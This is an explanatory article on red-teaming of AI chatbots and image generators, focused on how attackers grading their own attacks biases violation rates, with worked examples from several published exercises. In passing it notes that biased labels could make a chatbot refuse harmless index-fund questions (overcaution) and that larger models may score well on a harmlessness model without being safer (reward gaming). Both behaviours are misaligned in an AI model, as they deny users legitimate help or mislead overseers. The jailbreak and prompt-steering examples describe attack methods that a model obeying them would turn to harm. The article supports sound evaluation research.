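# Conflicts of interest when human red-teamers grade the failures they elicit

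## What is the conflict when red-teamers grade their own attacks?

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose to find out how it fails. The term comes from military simulations and spread to computer security, where red teams test a network by trying to break into it. In AI, the red-teamer, or attacker, usually types messages to a chatbot to try to make it produce something it should not, such as threats, private data or instructions for a crime. An output that breaks the rule under test is a violation. The violation rate, which researchers often call the attack success rate, is the share of attacks judged to have produced a violation.

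Much red-teaming is now automated, with one language model attacking another. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual. The automated ones mostly use separate programs to attack and to judge. Human red-teamers usually write the prompts, but in some exercises they also review the output for violations. Practitioners disagree about how much judging belongs to the job. In the interview study *Organization Matters* (2025), people at outsourcing firms described red-teaming as simulated attack aimed at technical risks, while employees of technology companies described more interpretive work, in which they assess how the system responds.

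When the attacker also decides whether the attack worked, the verdict comes from somebody who was hoping for a particular answer.

### One attack from start to finish

Suppose an organiser gives a red-teamer called Ines the rule "do not give financial advice", and notes that general questions about investment are fine. Ines and her conversation are invented, but Glaese, McAleese and colleagues tested a similar rule, with the same exception, on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022).

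She starts by asking what an index fund is, and the chatbot gives an acceptable explanation. She then mentions that her aunt has left her £4,000, which she will need for a deposit in the spring. Two messages later she asks, as if in passing, whether people who leave their money in a savings account are missing out. The chatbot replies that inflation reduces the value of savings, that many people prefer a broad index fund, and that £4,000 would be a sensible amount to start with. It adds that she could talk to an adviser.

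It is unclear whether the reply broke the rule. Most of it is general, but the remark about £4,000 is specific, and the suggestion to see an adviser is evidence that the reply followed the rule. Ines's form has two boxes, and she ticks "broke the rule".

The organiser counts her tick towards the violation rate. If the red-teamers held 200 conversations about this rule and ticked that box after 32 of them, the rate is 32/200, or 16%. The developer may also train on her tick. Developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the red-teamers' verdicts, then adjust the chatbot until the reward model predicts fewer violations. So if Ines was wrong, the published rate is a little too high, and the reward model is trained on one example that labels an acceptable answer as advice. Enough such examples could make the chatbot refuse to explain index funds.

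Where violations are rare, even occasional mistakes distort the rate badly. Take 1,000 attacks, of which 40 really break the rule. The red-teamers spot all 40, but they also tick "broke the rule" for one in twenty of the other 960. That adds 48 false claims, and the violation rate comes out at 8.8% instead of 4%. In general, if v is the true share of violations, m the share of them that the judge misses, and f the share of acceptable outputs that the judge wrongly counts, then

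measured rate = v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f

and for small v the second term can easily outweigh the first.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separate the criterion, which defines what counts as a success, from the judge, the person or program that applies it. For a company policy, they suggest treating the criterion as an expert's ruling on whether the response really violates the policy. During the exercise, organisers generally have the judge's verdicts but no direct access to the criterion. Readers of the violation rate, however, want to draw conclusions about the criterion.

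### Four roles, often fewer people

*Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, a 2024 policy brief by the economists Rehse, Valet and Walter, identifies at least four roles in a red-teaming exercise. The attacker tries to elicit violations. The judge, called a validator in the brief, decides whether an output is a violation and how serious it is. The organiser recruits both and gives them access to the model. The developer made the model and wants to know, or has to show, how well it withstands attacks.

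Ines is both attacker and judge, an arrangement that Rehse and colleagues describe as typical of companies' internal exercises. A developer that runs its own exercise is also the organiser. An engineer who attacks a model she helped build, then records her verdicts in a spreadsheet she designed, has a share in all four roles.

### A situation, not an accusation

In medicine, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one. For a red-teamer who grades her own attacks, the primary interest is a correct verdict. Secondary interests include money, standing among other red-teamers, and the satisfaction of beating the model. *Principles* describes most secondary interests as legitimate and even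 desirable. Red-teaming is unusual because the organiser deliberately creates one of them. The red-teamer is supposed to want a violation, and she would probably be bad at the work if she did not.

Under this definition, the red-teamer's position creates the conflict, even if her judgment is unaffected. Saying that she has a conflict therefore implies nothing about her honesty.

People with a conflict of interest often reply that others should judge their decisions and ignore their interests. The committee answers that those who rely on a decision often cannot check it, or cannot check it in time, and that many decisions are close calls. The reply is stronger in red-teaming than in medicine, because the transcript survives and a second person can read it in a few minutes. But somebody has to arrange that second reading, and it is least conclusive in borderline cases like the one above. Whether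 red-teamers who grade themselves actually report too many violations is a separate question. A study could test this directly by randomly assigning red-teamers to grade or not to grade their own attacks, but no known study has done so.

### How a claim can pay without a bonus

The most obvious financial conflict is a bonus for each failure found. A flat fee per conversation can also reward red-teamers for reporting failures. Suppose Ines earns £3 per conversation, and each conversation ends when she reports a violation or after twenty minutes. If she reports a violation after five minutes each time, she makes £36 an hour. If she never reports one, she makes £9. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid most of their crowdworkers per set of five conversations, so those who finished sooner earned more per hour. This gave them an incentive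 to finish quickly, but it doesn't show whether anyone graded an attack differently as a result. Red-teamers also have a financial reason to report more failures if the organiser gives future work to those who report the most.

Pay can also discourage red-teamers from reporting violations. If every reported violation requires a written explanation and a severity score, while "followed the rule" takes one click, a flat fee rewards Ines for letting things pass. At least twelve of the manual exercises in the review by Feffer and colleagues paid their red-teamers, but to know what that pay rewarded, one also has to know how much time reporting a violation takes and how much it saves.

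The developer's interest mostly runs opposite to the attacker's. A low violation rate helps to sell a product. Rehse and colleagues point out that developers currently choose both how to reward red-teamers and how to report the results, which invites cherry-picking of each, and that a developer who has to pay for every success saves money when there are fewer of them. So if the developer's own staff regrade Ines's conversations, her stake disappears from the verdict and another one enters. An independent grade has to come from someone who did not carry out the attack and who gains nothing from the answer. (Developers are not of one mind here. A team that collects failures as training material may well be glad of a high count.)

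### Why an outsider might disagree with the attacker

Suppose an outsider reads Ines's conversation and ticks "followed the rule". This could have happened for at least four reasons, and we can't tell from the two ticks which one applies.

Ines may have exaggerated knowingly. She thought the reply was acceptable, but she wanted to be paid and move on.

Or she saw what she was hoping to see. She had spent a quarter of an hour steering the conversation towards a personal recommendation, so when the figure of £4,000 appeared, she noticed it more than the general sentences around it. She would sincerely believe her grade was right. The National Academies committee cites social science research suggesting that even small gifts may sway decisions, and that this kind of influence may work without the person being aware of it.

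She may also know something the outsider does not. Ines remembers that she needs the money in the spring, which makes a share fund a poor place for it, and she knows that her question about "people" was about herself. An outsider who skims the last exchange misses both. An attacker who chose a topic because she knows it well can also be the better judge of the answer. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, noticed while labelling model outputs that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

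Finally, the two may draw the line in different places. They may disagree, for example, about whether "a sensible amount to start with" is advice. Reasonable people differ more over harm in general than over a narrow rule. In *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study of language models, annotators who belonged to the group concerned judged the hate-speech rule broken in 50% of dialogues, against 40% for annotators from outside it. Pay isn't needed to explain that gap. Researchers also don't always say where the line is. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own.

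Knowing exaggeration and motivated perception are biases because they move the verdict towards what the attacker wants. Both lead to over-claiming, which means reporting a violation that an informed judge without a stake would reject. Over-claiming can be sincere. Better knowledge is not a bias, and the definition includes the word "informed" to account for it. If the outsider would have agreed with Ines after reading the whole conversation properly, she did not over-claim. Ordinary disagreement is not a bias either, but it makes the biases easier to act on. A red-teamer who exaggerates only has to read a vague rule generously, whereas a precise rule would force her to write down something plainly false.

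In practice the four are hard to distinguish, perhaps most of all better knowledge and motivated perception. Knowing which failure she was trying to elicit helps Ines recognise it, but also tempts her to see it when it hasn't occurred.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers who have two verdicts on each conversation usually report how well they match. The plain percentage flatters the judges, because two people who both say "no violation" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose Ines and an outsider each grade the same 100 conversations:

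| | Outsider: violation | Outsider: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines: violation | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Ines: no violation | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 conversations, or 0.80. If each had handed out the same number of verdicts at random, both would have said "violation" in 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 of cases and both "no violation" in 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, so chance alone gives 0.62. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

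κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. Wan and colleagues compared eight automated evaluators with one researcher's labels on 1,040 model responses, very few of which the researcher had labeled as successful attacks. The worst evaluator still matched the researcher on 92% of responses, but its kappa was 0.21. The best evaluator's kappa was 0.81. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, has the same two reference points. Glaese and colleagues found an alpha of 0.53 for whether a dialogue broke any of several specific harm rules, and only 0.37 for whether it was harmful in general.

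Kappa does not show the direction of disagreement, which limits its use for detecting conflicts of interest. In the table, Ines claims 15 violations that the outsider rejects and passes over 5 that the outsider sees. If the two numbers were swapped, making her the more lenient grader, kappa would still be 0.47. Anyone looking for over-claiming therefore needs the two kinds of disagreement listed separately. Even then, a lopsided count does not prove that a stake influenced the grading. Two of Wan and colleagues' evaluators were programs with nothing to gain, yet their disagreements with the researcher were also lopsided. A simple search for refusal phrases counted 27 successes that the researcher had not and missed 7 that the researcher had counted, while a trained classifier added 6 and missed 21.

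## Who grades the attacks in published red-team exercises?

Readers have to check the protocol to learn who graded the attacks, because a violation rate alone doesn't show this. Organisations vary in how much of the protocol they publish. Anthropic and DeepMind both published detailed protocols in 2022, and in both exercises the attackers graded their own attacks. Other organisers have used separate judges, though the attacker's opinion often still has some influence on the grade.

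### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Each task consisted of five conversations. Before each one, the crowdworker wrote a short description of the attack they planned to try. They then chatted with an AI assistant that ran on one of several models, chosen at random and not disclosed to them. After every message, the crowdworker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers asked for four rounds but did not enforce this. At the end, the crowdworker rated how well they had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad, from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful").

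The researchers chose not to define "harmful" because they considered it too complex and subjective. They left that judgment to the crowdworkers, so each crowdworker decided what counted as a failure while hoping to get one.

MTurk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. The paper describes no bonus for successful attacks, and a rating of 0 completed a conversation just as a rating of 4 did, so neither rating paid more. The MTurk fee did reward speed, which Ganguli and colleagues blame for a number of template attacks. For example, some crowdworkers asked for an insult beginning with a certain letter, then changed the target and the letter each time. These attacks took almost no thought, but each counts as much towards the success rate as a careful one.

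Most ratings were near 0 or 4, with more near 0. The crowdworkers reported success in about 35% of attacks. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, so their grading habits largely determined the reported success rate.

Self-grading does less damage to comparisons between models than to the 35% itself. The formula for the measured rate, in which v is the true share of violations, m the share that judges miss and f the share of acceptable outputs that they wrongly count, can also be written as f + v(1 − m − f). If the attackers make the same kinds of mistakes with two models, f disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other:

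difference in measured rates = (v₁ − v₂)(1 − m − f)

The safer model still scores better, but by a smaller margin. With m and f both at 10%, for example, true rates of 20% and 10% become measured rates of 26% and 18%. Random assignment and hiding the model's identity helped, because crowdworkers could not go easier on a model they believed to be safe. Ganguli and colleagues also repeated their comparison with a statistical model that gave each crowdworker a separate baseline, to allow for people who always rate generously, and the main results held. The assumption of equal mistakes could still fail, because one kind of model in the exercise tended to give evasive answers, which give an eager attacker less to misread.

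### What the second readers found

The researchers then drew 1,000 transcripts at random, 500 from each of two large models, and three reviewers read each one. The reviewers answered the same question, how successful the attacker had been, on the same scale. All of them were recruited through Upwork and earned at least $20 an hour.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. It was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes (3 or 4) and no (anything lower). Leaving out the attacker raised agreement a little on both scales, to 0.55 on the yes/no scale.

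Reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.55, but a rough calculation puts their agreement with the attacker at about 0.43. The four raters form six pairs, three of two reviewers and three of a reviewer and the attacker. If everyone says yes about equally often, Fleiss's kappa for the whole group is close to the average over the pairs. The group's kappa was 0.49, so the pairs that include the attacker must average about 0.43. This fits an attacker effect, meaning that attackers graded differently from outsiders.

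Kappa measures agreement, so it doesn't show whether the attackers graded too generously or too strictly. An attacker who hoped for an outrageous reply and got a mildly rude one, for example, might rate the attack 1 where a reviewer would give it 3. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers rejected an attack that the attacker had rated a success, or upgraded one that the attacker had rated a failure. Outsiders can't easily count these cases themselves, because the description of the public dataset lists the attacker's rating for every transcript but only topic labels from the reviewers.

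The cause is just as uncertain. Nearly all the attackers came from MTurk, and all the reviewers came from Upwork. The reviewers shared a chat channel where they could ask questions, swap examples and talk to the research staff, which may have taught them to grade alike. The attackers knew what they were trying to do. Any of these differences could have lowered the attackers' agreement with the reviewers, even if no attacker cared about the result.

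Agreement of 0.55 isn't high either. People with no stake in an attack often disagreed about it, which is unsurprising, since nobody had told them what counted as harmful. The researchers were also unsure whether crowdworkers who asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs knew enough to judge the answers. If neither the attacker nor the reviewers can tell working instructions from nonsense, they may all agree on the wrong grade.

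### A second measure from the same people

Ganguli and colleagues used both self-ratings and scores from a harmlessness model, a language model that gives more harmful replies lower scores. For each conversation, they took the lowest score that any of the assistant's replies received.

The researchers trained the harmlessness model to predict which of two replies a crowdworker would pick as more harmful, using choices the crowdworkers made during their own attacks. The model's scores are therefore based on the attackers' judgments. The training used attacks on only one system, which is why the researchers collected nearly 18,000 attacks on that system and far fewer on each of the others.

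This measure is safer than self-ratings in some respects. A crowdworker who says that one reply is worse than another isn't claiming that either is bad, so a habit of exaggerating success has no obvious way to affect the choice. The harmlessness model also applies one standard to every transcript, regardless of the attacker. But it learned that standard from the crowdworkers. If they had an odd idea of harm, both measures would reflect it, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement with an outsider would be.

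The researchers also used the harmlessness model to build some of the systems that they were testing. They compared four kinds:

| System | How the researchers made it | Role of the harmlessness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model with one example conversation | None |
| Prompted | A language model with 14 examples of good behaviour | None |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies | Selects the two least harmful |
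| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | Further training of the prompted model | Supplies the scores that training tries to raise |

The last two systems were therefore bound to do well on a measure based on the same scores. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge this for the RLHF models in a footnote.

This affects the paper's best-known finding, that RLHF models become harder to attack as they get larger. The harmlessness scores show this trend between 2.7 billion and 52 billion parameters, but the attackers' own ratings show no clear trend with size for any of the four systems. The trend may be real and the self-ratings too noisy to reveal it, or the larger models may have become better at getting high scores from the harmlessness model without becoming much safer in their attackers' judgment. Reviewers with no stake could have helped settle this, but they read transcripts only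 from the largest models, so their grades can't be used to compare sizes.

On both measures, rejection sampling made the model particularly hard to attack, and the prompted model did about as badly as the plain one. These findings are better supported than those that appear on only one measure, although both measures depend on the crowdworkers and the rejection-sampling system used the harmlessness model to select its replies.

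### Sparrow's attackers and the rule model

In DeepMind's exercise, Glaese and colleagues showed each participant one rule, such as the rule about financial advice, and asked them to lead the chatbot Sparrow into breaking it. The same participant then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule, choosing among five answers from "definitely break" to "definitely follow", with "unsure" in the middle. The researchers discarded the "unsure" answers and merged the others into two groups. Based on the attackers' remaining verdicts, they reported that Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations.

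All participants could practise on five to ten examples with model answers. The researchers then tested grading skill more strictly in people who rated rule-breaking as a separate job than in those who attacked. They mixed conversations with an obvious right answer into the raters' work and kept only the data from raters who got at least 75% of them right. They asked the attackers some simple questions about the instructions.

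DeepMind then used the verdicts at several points in training. It trained a rule model to estimate whether Sparrow had broken a given rule in a given conversation. During reinforcement learning, the rule model's estimates formed part of the reward. Sparrow could also write eight candidate replies to a question, and the rule model helped to select one. DeepMind also trained Sparrow to imitate its own replies from attack conversations in which the raters had found no broken rule and considered the replies good.

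Besides falsely reporting violations, an attacker could overlook a real one, which Sparrow might then learn to imitate. The researchers set aside 30% of the conversations to test the rule model, but the labels on those came from the same process. The test could therefore measure how well the model predicted the labels, but not whether the labels were biased in one direction.

Some of the labels may have come from people other than the attackers. The attackers produced 14,576 conversations, while DeepMind's training data for the rule model contained about 27,500 ratings, and the researchers also had participants read and rate conversations. The published breakdown lists ratings by rule and doesn't separate the attackers' ratings from the rest.

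Glaese and colleagues arranged independent grading for one comparison, which tested whether narrow rules work better than a general rule against harm. The attackers' verdicts could not be used to answer this because each attacker had judged only the rule they were given. The researchers therefore had other participants rate 1,078 conversations against all the rules, with two raters for each rule. They note that this "is not our usual protocol". These raters found more violations of a specific rule when the attacker had been targeting that rule than when the attacker had been looking for harm in general. The comparison did not measure how often the attackers' individual verdicts were right.

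### The cost of reading other people's attacks

There are good reasons to let attackers grade their own attacks. They have already read the conversation, so they can grade it in a few seconds. Someone else would have to read it from the beginning, including harmful text they did not choose.

To address this second problem, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals who had worked on harmful content at large technology companies. They treated reviewing as potentially riskier than attacking. The researchers warned attackers, let them stick to topics they felt comfortable with, and encouraged them to take breaks or alternate with less unpleasant work. Reviewers could preview the harmful text in a conversation and skip it. The researchers also restricted reviewing to a small group with whom they were in daily contact. The chat channel was meant to give these reviewers company and support,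 though it may also have made their grades more alike.

A survey of the reviewers found little distress. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". But the 49 responses came from only 15 people, and the survey was optional.

DeepMind's surveys allow a rough comparison between attacking and reading. Glaese and colleagues asked participants whether the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without harmful language. Participants said it had in 12 of 533 surveys completed after attacking (2.3%) and 13 of 209 completed after rating other people's conversations (6.2%). The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign people to the two tasks at random. Still, the difference makes sense, because an attacker decides how far to go, while a reader may have seen the worst part of a conversation before deciding to skip it.

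DeepMind also capped the data it collected on the most sensitive rules to avoid exposing participants too often. Under such a cap, a second reading of one attack may take the place of a new attack.

The professionals whom Ganguli and colleagues interviewed recommended paying for time, because quotas add to the stress of the work. Hourly pay is also better for the data, because it gives people less reason to rush or to use templates. Anthropic followed this advice for its reviewers, but not for the attackers on MTurk.

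### Exercises with separate judges

Google took a different approach with LaMDA, a family of chatbot models it described in the same year. Some crowdworkers tried to make LaMDA violate its safety objectives, but as Glaese and colleagues note, labelling the transcripts was a separate step. Three other crowdworkers judged each reply, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it violated an objective. Google counted a reply as safe only if at least two of the three answered "no" for every objective, so one "no" and two "maybes" made a reply unsafe. Separate judges remove the attacker's stake in the grading, but Google, the developer, still decided how to count the judges' doubts.

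Google's final test also removed the live attacker. Google took adversarial conversations held back from training, had the model write the next reply, and gave that reply to the raters, so no one taking part had spent twenty minutes hoping the model would fail. The drawback is that old attacks can't adapt to a new model the way a live attacker would.

In *STAR*, the attacker records after each conversation whether the chatbot broke the assigned rule or any other, but two other people make the assessment. These annotators rate the conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and explain their ratings in writing. If the ratings differ by two or more points, a third person reads the conversation and both explanations, then gives a rating. The researchers keep all the ratings. They applied this procedure to 8,360 conversations and paid everyone for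 their time.

The same person could attack in one conversation and judge another, as long as they never saw the same conversation twice. No one graded their own work, but a judge may well have been an attacker shortly before. It is unclear whether such people judge more like attackers or more like outsiders, though they are at least familiar with the ways a conversation can go wrong.

Two annotators can reach opposite conclusions without a third person being called in to arbitrate. If one thinks the chatbot probably broke the rule and the other thinks it probably did not, their answers are adjacent on the four-point scale and fall below the threshold for arbitration. Borderline cases, where an annotator's stake in the outcome could most easily affect the verdict, can therefore stay unresolved.

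The written explanations also show a disagreement that an attacker grading their own attacks is unlikely to raise. Some annotators blamed the attacker when the attacker had forced or tricked the chatbot into a harmful reply, while others asked only whether the reply broke the rule. Judges who blame the attacker will report fewer violations than the attacker does, so over-claiming doesn't explain the whole gap. Agreement in *STAR* was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced it to yes and no. The judges had no stake in the conversations they rated, so most of that disagreement must have another cause.

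Scale AI, a company that provides data and red-teaming services to AI developers, has judges check the attackers' claims instead of grading everything afresh. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested how well experienced red-teamers could get past the defences of several models. For each of 240 harmful requests, an attacker had up to 30 minutes and then rated the attempt as failed, partially successful or fully successful. The next step depended on that rating:

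- After a partial success, a second attacker started again from scratch.
- After a claim of full success, a reviewer checked whether the model's answer really fulfilled the harmful request.
- If the reviewer rejected the claim, another attacker tried, and a second reviewer checked any full success that this attacker reported.
- Claims that a reviewer had approved went to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which had the final say.

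The attackers could not add to the published success rate on their own, but reviewers saw only the attempts that attackers claimed were full successes. If an attacker rated a successful attempt as a failure, no reviewer would correct the mistake.

Checks of this kind are good at removing false claims, but they also remove some true ones. Suppose that the attacker, the reviewer and GPT-4o each recognise 90% of real violations and wrongly accept 20% of harmless answers. If their mistakes are independent, 0.9³ or about 73% of the real violations pass all three checks, along with 0.2³ or 0.8% of the harmless answers. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because an answer that misleads one judge tends to mislead the next. Even so, the checks tend to undercount violations, and Li and colleagues describe their estimate of the human success rate as conservative.

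Repeated attempts, by contrast, raise the published rate above what a single attacker would achieve. Up to three people could work on the same request, and the rate is the share of requests for which any of them eventually succeeded. It is therefore a different quantity from Anthropic's 35% or Sparrow's 8%, apart from any difference in who graded.

Scale AI, the organiser, also has an interest in the result, because it sells human red-teaming and the study found that humans succeeded far more often than automated attacks. A separate reviewer does not remove the company's interest. Using GPT-4o offers some protection, since the researchers gave it the same grading instructions for human and automated attacks. In a second experiment, on biology knowledge that could be misused, those instructions were not suitable, and the researchers graded all the submissions themselves.

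### Who grades now

The 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues shows that self-grading continued after the 2022 exercises. It describes several exercises in detail, four of which appear here. KAIST is a South Korean university, Gray Swan is an AI security company, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Exercise | What participants do with their results | Pay |
|---|---|---|
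| Meta, 2021 | Mark each reply from the chatbot as acceptable or not | Crowdwork pay |
| KAIST, 2026 | Judge how harmful the chatbot's responses are | $38 for a session of less than an hour |
| Gray Swan, 2026 | Report weaknesses and work with administrators to fix them | $2,000 for ten hours |
| UK AISI, 2025 | Submit entries for the organisers to review | Prize money |

The KAIST exercise resembles Anthropic's in the respects that matter here. Its instructions were to make the AI say something harmful and then judge how harmful the response was, with few guidelines for judging. The participants had personal experience of the stereotypes they were trying to elicit, which concern people connected with South Korea's regional universities, so they may have recognised insults that an outsider would miss. But they had also just spent part of an hour trying to provoke those insults. Pay was fixed,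 so they had no direct financial reason to report more of them.

Gray Swan's participants were security professionals who attacked computer systems, and they also received a fixed amount. Their claims are easier to check because an administrator can try a reported way into a system, whereas repeating a remark doesn't settle whether it is offensive. In the UK AISI competition, payment did depend on success, and the organisers, not the attackers, reviewed the results.

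The review's lists do not provide a reliable count of how many of its 38 manual exercises let attackers grade themselves. The lists sort exercises by whether participants write prompts or evaluate outputs, and they place the Anthropic, Meta and KAIST exercises under prompting alone, although participants in all three also reviewed outputs, according to another part of the review. The lists are also incomplete on incentives, with twelve exercises that paid, two under non-monetary incentives and 24 in neither group. Some of those that paid rewarded performance, and some also appealed to the red-teamers' wish to make AI safer. That wish also gives red-teamers a stake in the results, though it might make one person eager to find failures and another careful to report them correctly.

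Other parts of the protocol can change the violation rate even when the judge stays the same. Feffer and colleagues tested this with 22,500 simulated attacks. One language model carried out all the attacks, another judged all the results, and only the attacker's instructions varied. The instructions were adapted from real human exercises, including Anthropic's. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. The original instructions differed in several ways, so the effect of any single feature is hard to isolate, and human attackers might respond differently. But if one exercise reports twice the violation rate of another, the wording of the task could explain the difference as easily as who graded it. Some published reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

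## How many self-reported failures survive a second opinion?

When research teams have asked other people to check the failures that attackers reported, between one in seven and one in two were not confirmed. The clearest figures come from two projects in which workers tried to catch a model giving wrong answers, not harmful ones. Whether an answer is wrong is usually easier to check than whether a reply is offensive.

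### Trick questions about photographs

For *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), Sheng, Singh and colleagues paid MTurk workers to fool a model that answers questions about photographs. A worker typed a question about a photograph, read the model's answer and reported whether it was wrong. The workers reported fooling the model with 33,074 of 75,669 questions, or 43.7%. Two other workers then checked each claim, with a third to break ties. They confirmed 28,522 claims, or 37.7% of all the questions, and left 4,552 unconfirmed, about 14% of the claims.

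The validators judged both whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that a person needs the photograph and nothing else to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because nobody needs a photograph to answer it. If the model had answered "Chicago", the worker would have been right to report a mistake, but the validators would still have rejected the question. The published totals don't separate these cases from the ones where the model had answered correctly, so the share of claims that validators rejected because the model was right could be well below 14%.

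Workers had an incentive to overclaim, because reporting a success let them stop at once, while those who didn't report one had to ask at least ten questions, or ask three and skip the photograph. But Sheng and colleagues paid a bonus only if two validators agreed that the question was valid and had fooled the model. The workers had also passed a quiz on judging answers and spotting invalid questions. The 14% therefore comes from people with some training in grading and a bonus at stake, and the share of false claims could be higher in an exercise where nobody checks.

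The validators' verdicts weren't conclusive either. Sheng and colleagues next had ten people answer each confirmed question. When asked how many people were visible in one room, five answered 6, three answered 7, one answered 5 and one answered 8. It is hard to be sure that the model's answer was wrong, whatever number it gave. The model also scored about 10% on the finished dataset, which in theory contained only questions it had failed. On a subset of questions where all ten people agreed, it scored at most 0.1%. The rest of its score presumably came from questions where some of the ten gave the same answer as the model, even though the attacker and two validators had rejected that answer.

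### A claim that nobody had to make

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used a similar procedure for natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers gave each worker a passage and one of these labels, and the worker wrote a statement to fit the label. If the model chose a different label, the software recorded an apparent error and the job was complete. Otherwise the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and up to ten in later rounds, which used stronger models. Two other people checked each apparent error, and a third broke ties.

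| Round | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Apparent errors that fell away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% |
| All | 18.5% | 9.5% | 49% |

About half of the apparent errors did not survive a second opinion, but this doesn't mean that the workers lied about them, since they never had to say that the model was wrong. A worker might mean to write a definitely correct statement but, through careless or ambiguous wording, write a doubtful one. If the model then answered "neither", the software counted an error even though the model was right. As with the photographs, the bonus depended on confirmation, so a worker gained little from a bad statement except finishing earlier.

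Checkers could disagree even about careful statements. One passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The worker wrote that they are good for both kinds of combat, a statement meant to be definitely incorrect. The model called it definitely correct. One of the first two checkers agreed with the worker and the other chose "neither", so the reported failure survived only because the third checker agreed with the worker.

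With three possible labels, the model can be wrong even when the checkers reject the worker's claim. Suppose the worker intended "definitely correct", the model chose "definitely incorrect", and both checkers chose "neither". Both the worker and the model were wrong. Nie and colleagues kept examples like this for training, with the checkers' label, but did not count them as confirmed errors.

The paper also reports a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.7 in every round between the writer and the first two checkers, which is much better agreement than red-teaming studies usually find. This figure is easy to misuse because Nie and colleagues calculated it on the examples they set aside for testing, which they had drawn only from confirmed errors. It therefore excludes the examples on which the checkers had overruled the writer.

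### Unsafe images

Disagreements about harm are harder to settle. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to make image generators produce unsafe pictures from innocent-sounding prompts, such as "sleeping horse in ketchup". Participants picked an image they considered harmful, labelled the type of harm and submitted it. Five professional raters, from a pool of 14 trained in safety annotation, then judged each submission. Each rater who judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe added 0.2 points to the participant's score on the public leaderboard.

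At least three of the five raters considered the image safe in about 29% of the 1,518 submissions. The researchers classed all the other images as unsafe, even if the raters were split or unsure, so the share without clear support may be larger. The contest also required a safe prompt, and the published breakdown implies that only about 31% of submissions combined a safe prompt with an unsafe image. The survival rate is therefore about 71% if participants claimed only that the image was unsafe, and about 31% if they also claimed that the prompt was safe.

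It also depends heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Images labelled by participants | Images labelled by at least three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 38 |

These are totals, so the 769 images in the right-hand column may not all be among the 821 in the left. Even so, the gap for stereotypes is large. Participants probably didn't exaggerate nearly all of their 407 claims in a contest where only the raters could award points. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences shape what they see as a stereotype, and acknowledge that the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. For instance, one prompt about people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes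 of Black people, but a rater who didn't know the stereotype would not recognize it in a picture of a meal.

The researchers tested the raters by mixing in images with known answers, and the raters got 92% right on average. This kind of test is useful for identifying careless raters, but less useful for identifying raters who lack some cultural knowledge, unless whoever chose the test images had that knowledge and thought to include images that required it.

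One participant sent in more than a third of all submissions, so the 29% depends heavily on what that person considered an unsafe image.

### How offensive is offensive?

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) collected Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of 5,784 conversations in which crowdworkers goaded chatbots into saying offensive things. The crowdworkers labelled every reply during the conversation by estimating how much of the population would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half, or more than half. Three other people then verified the labels.

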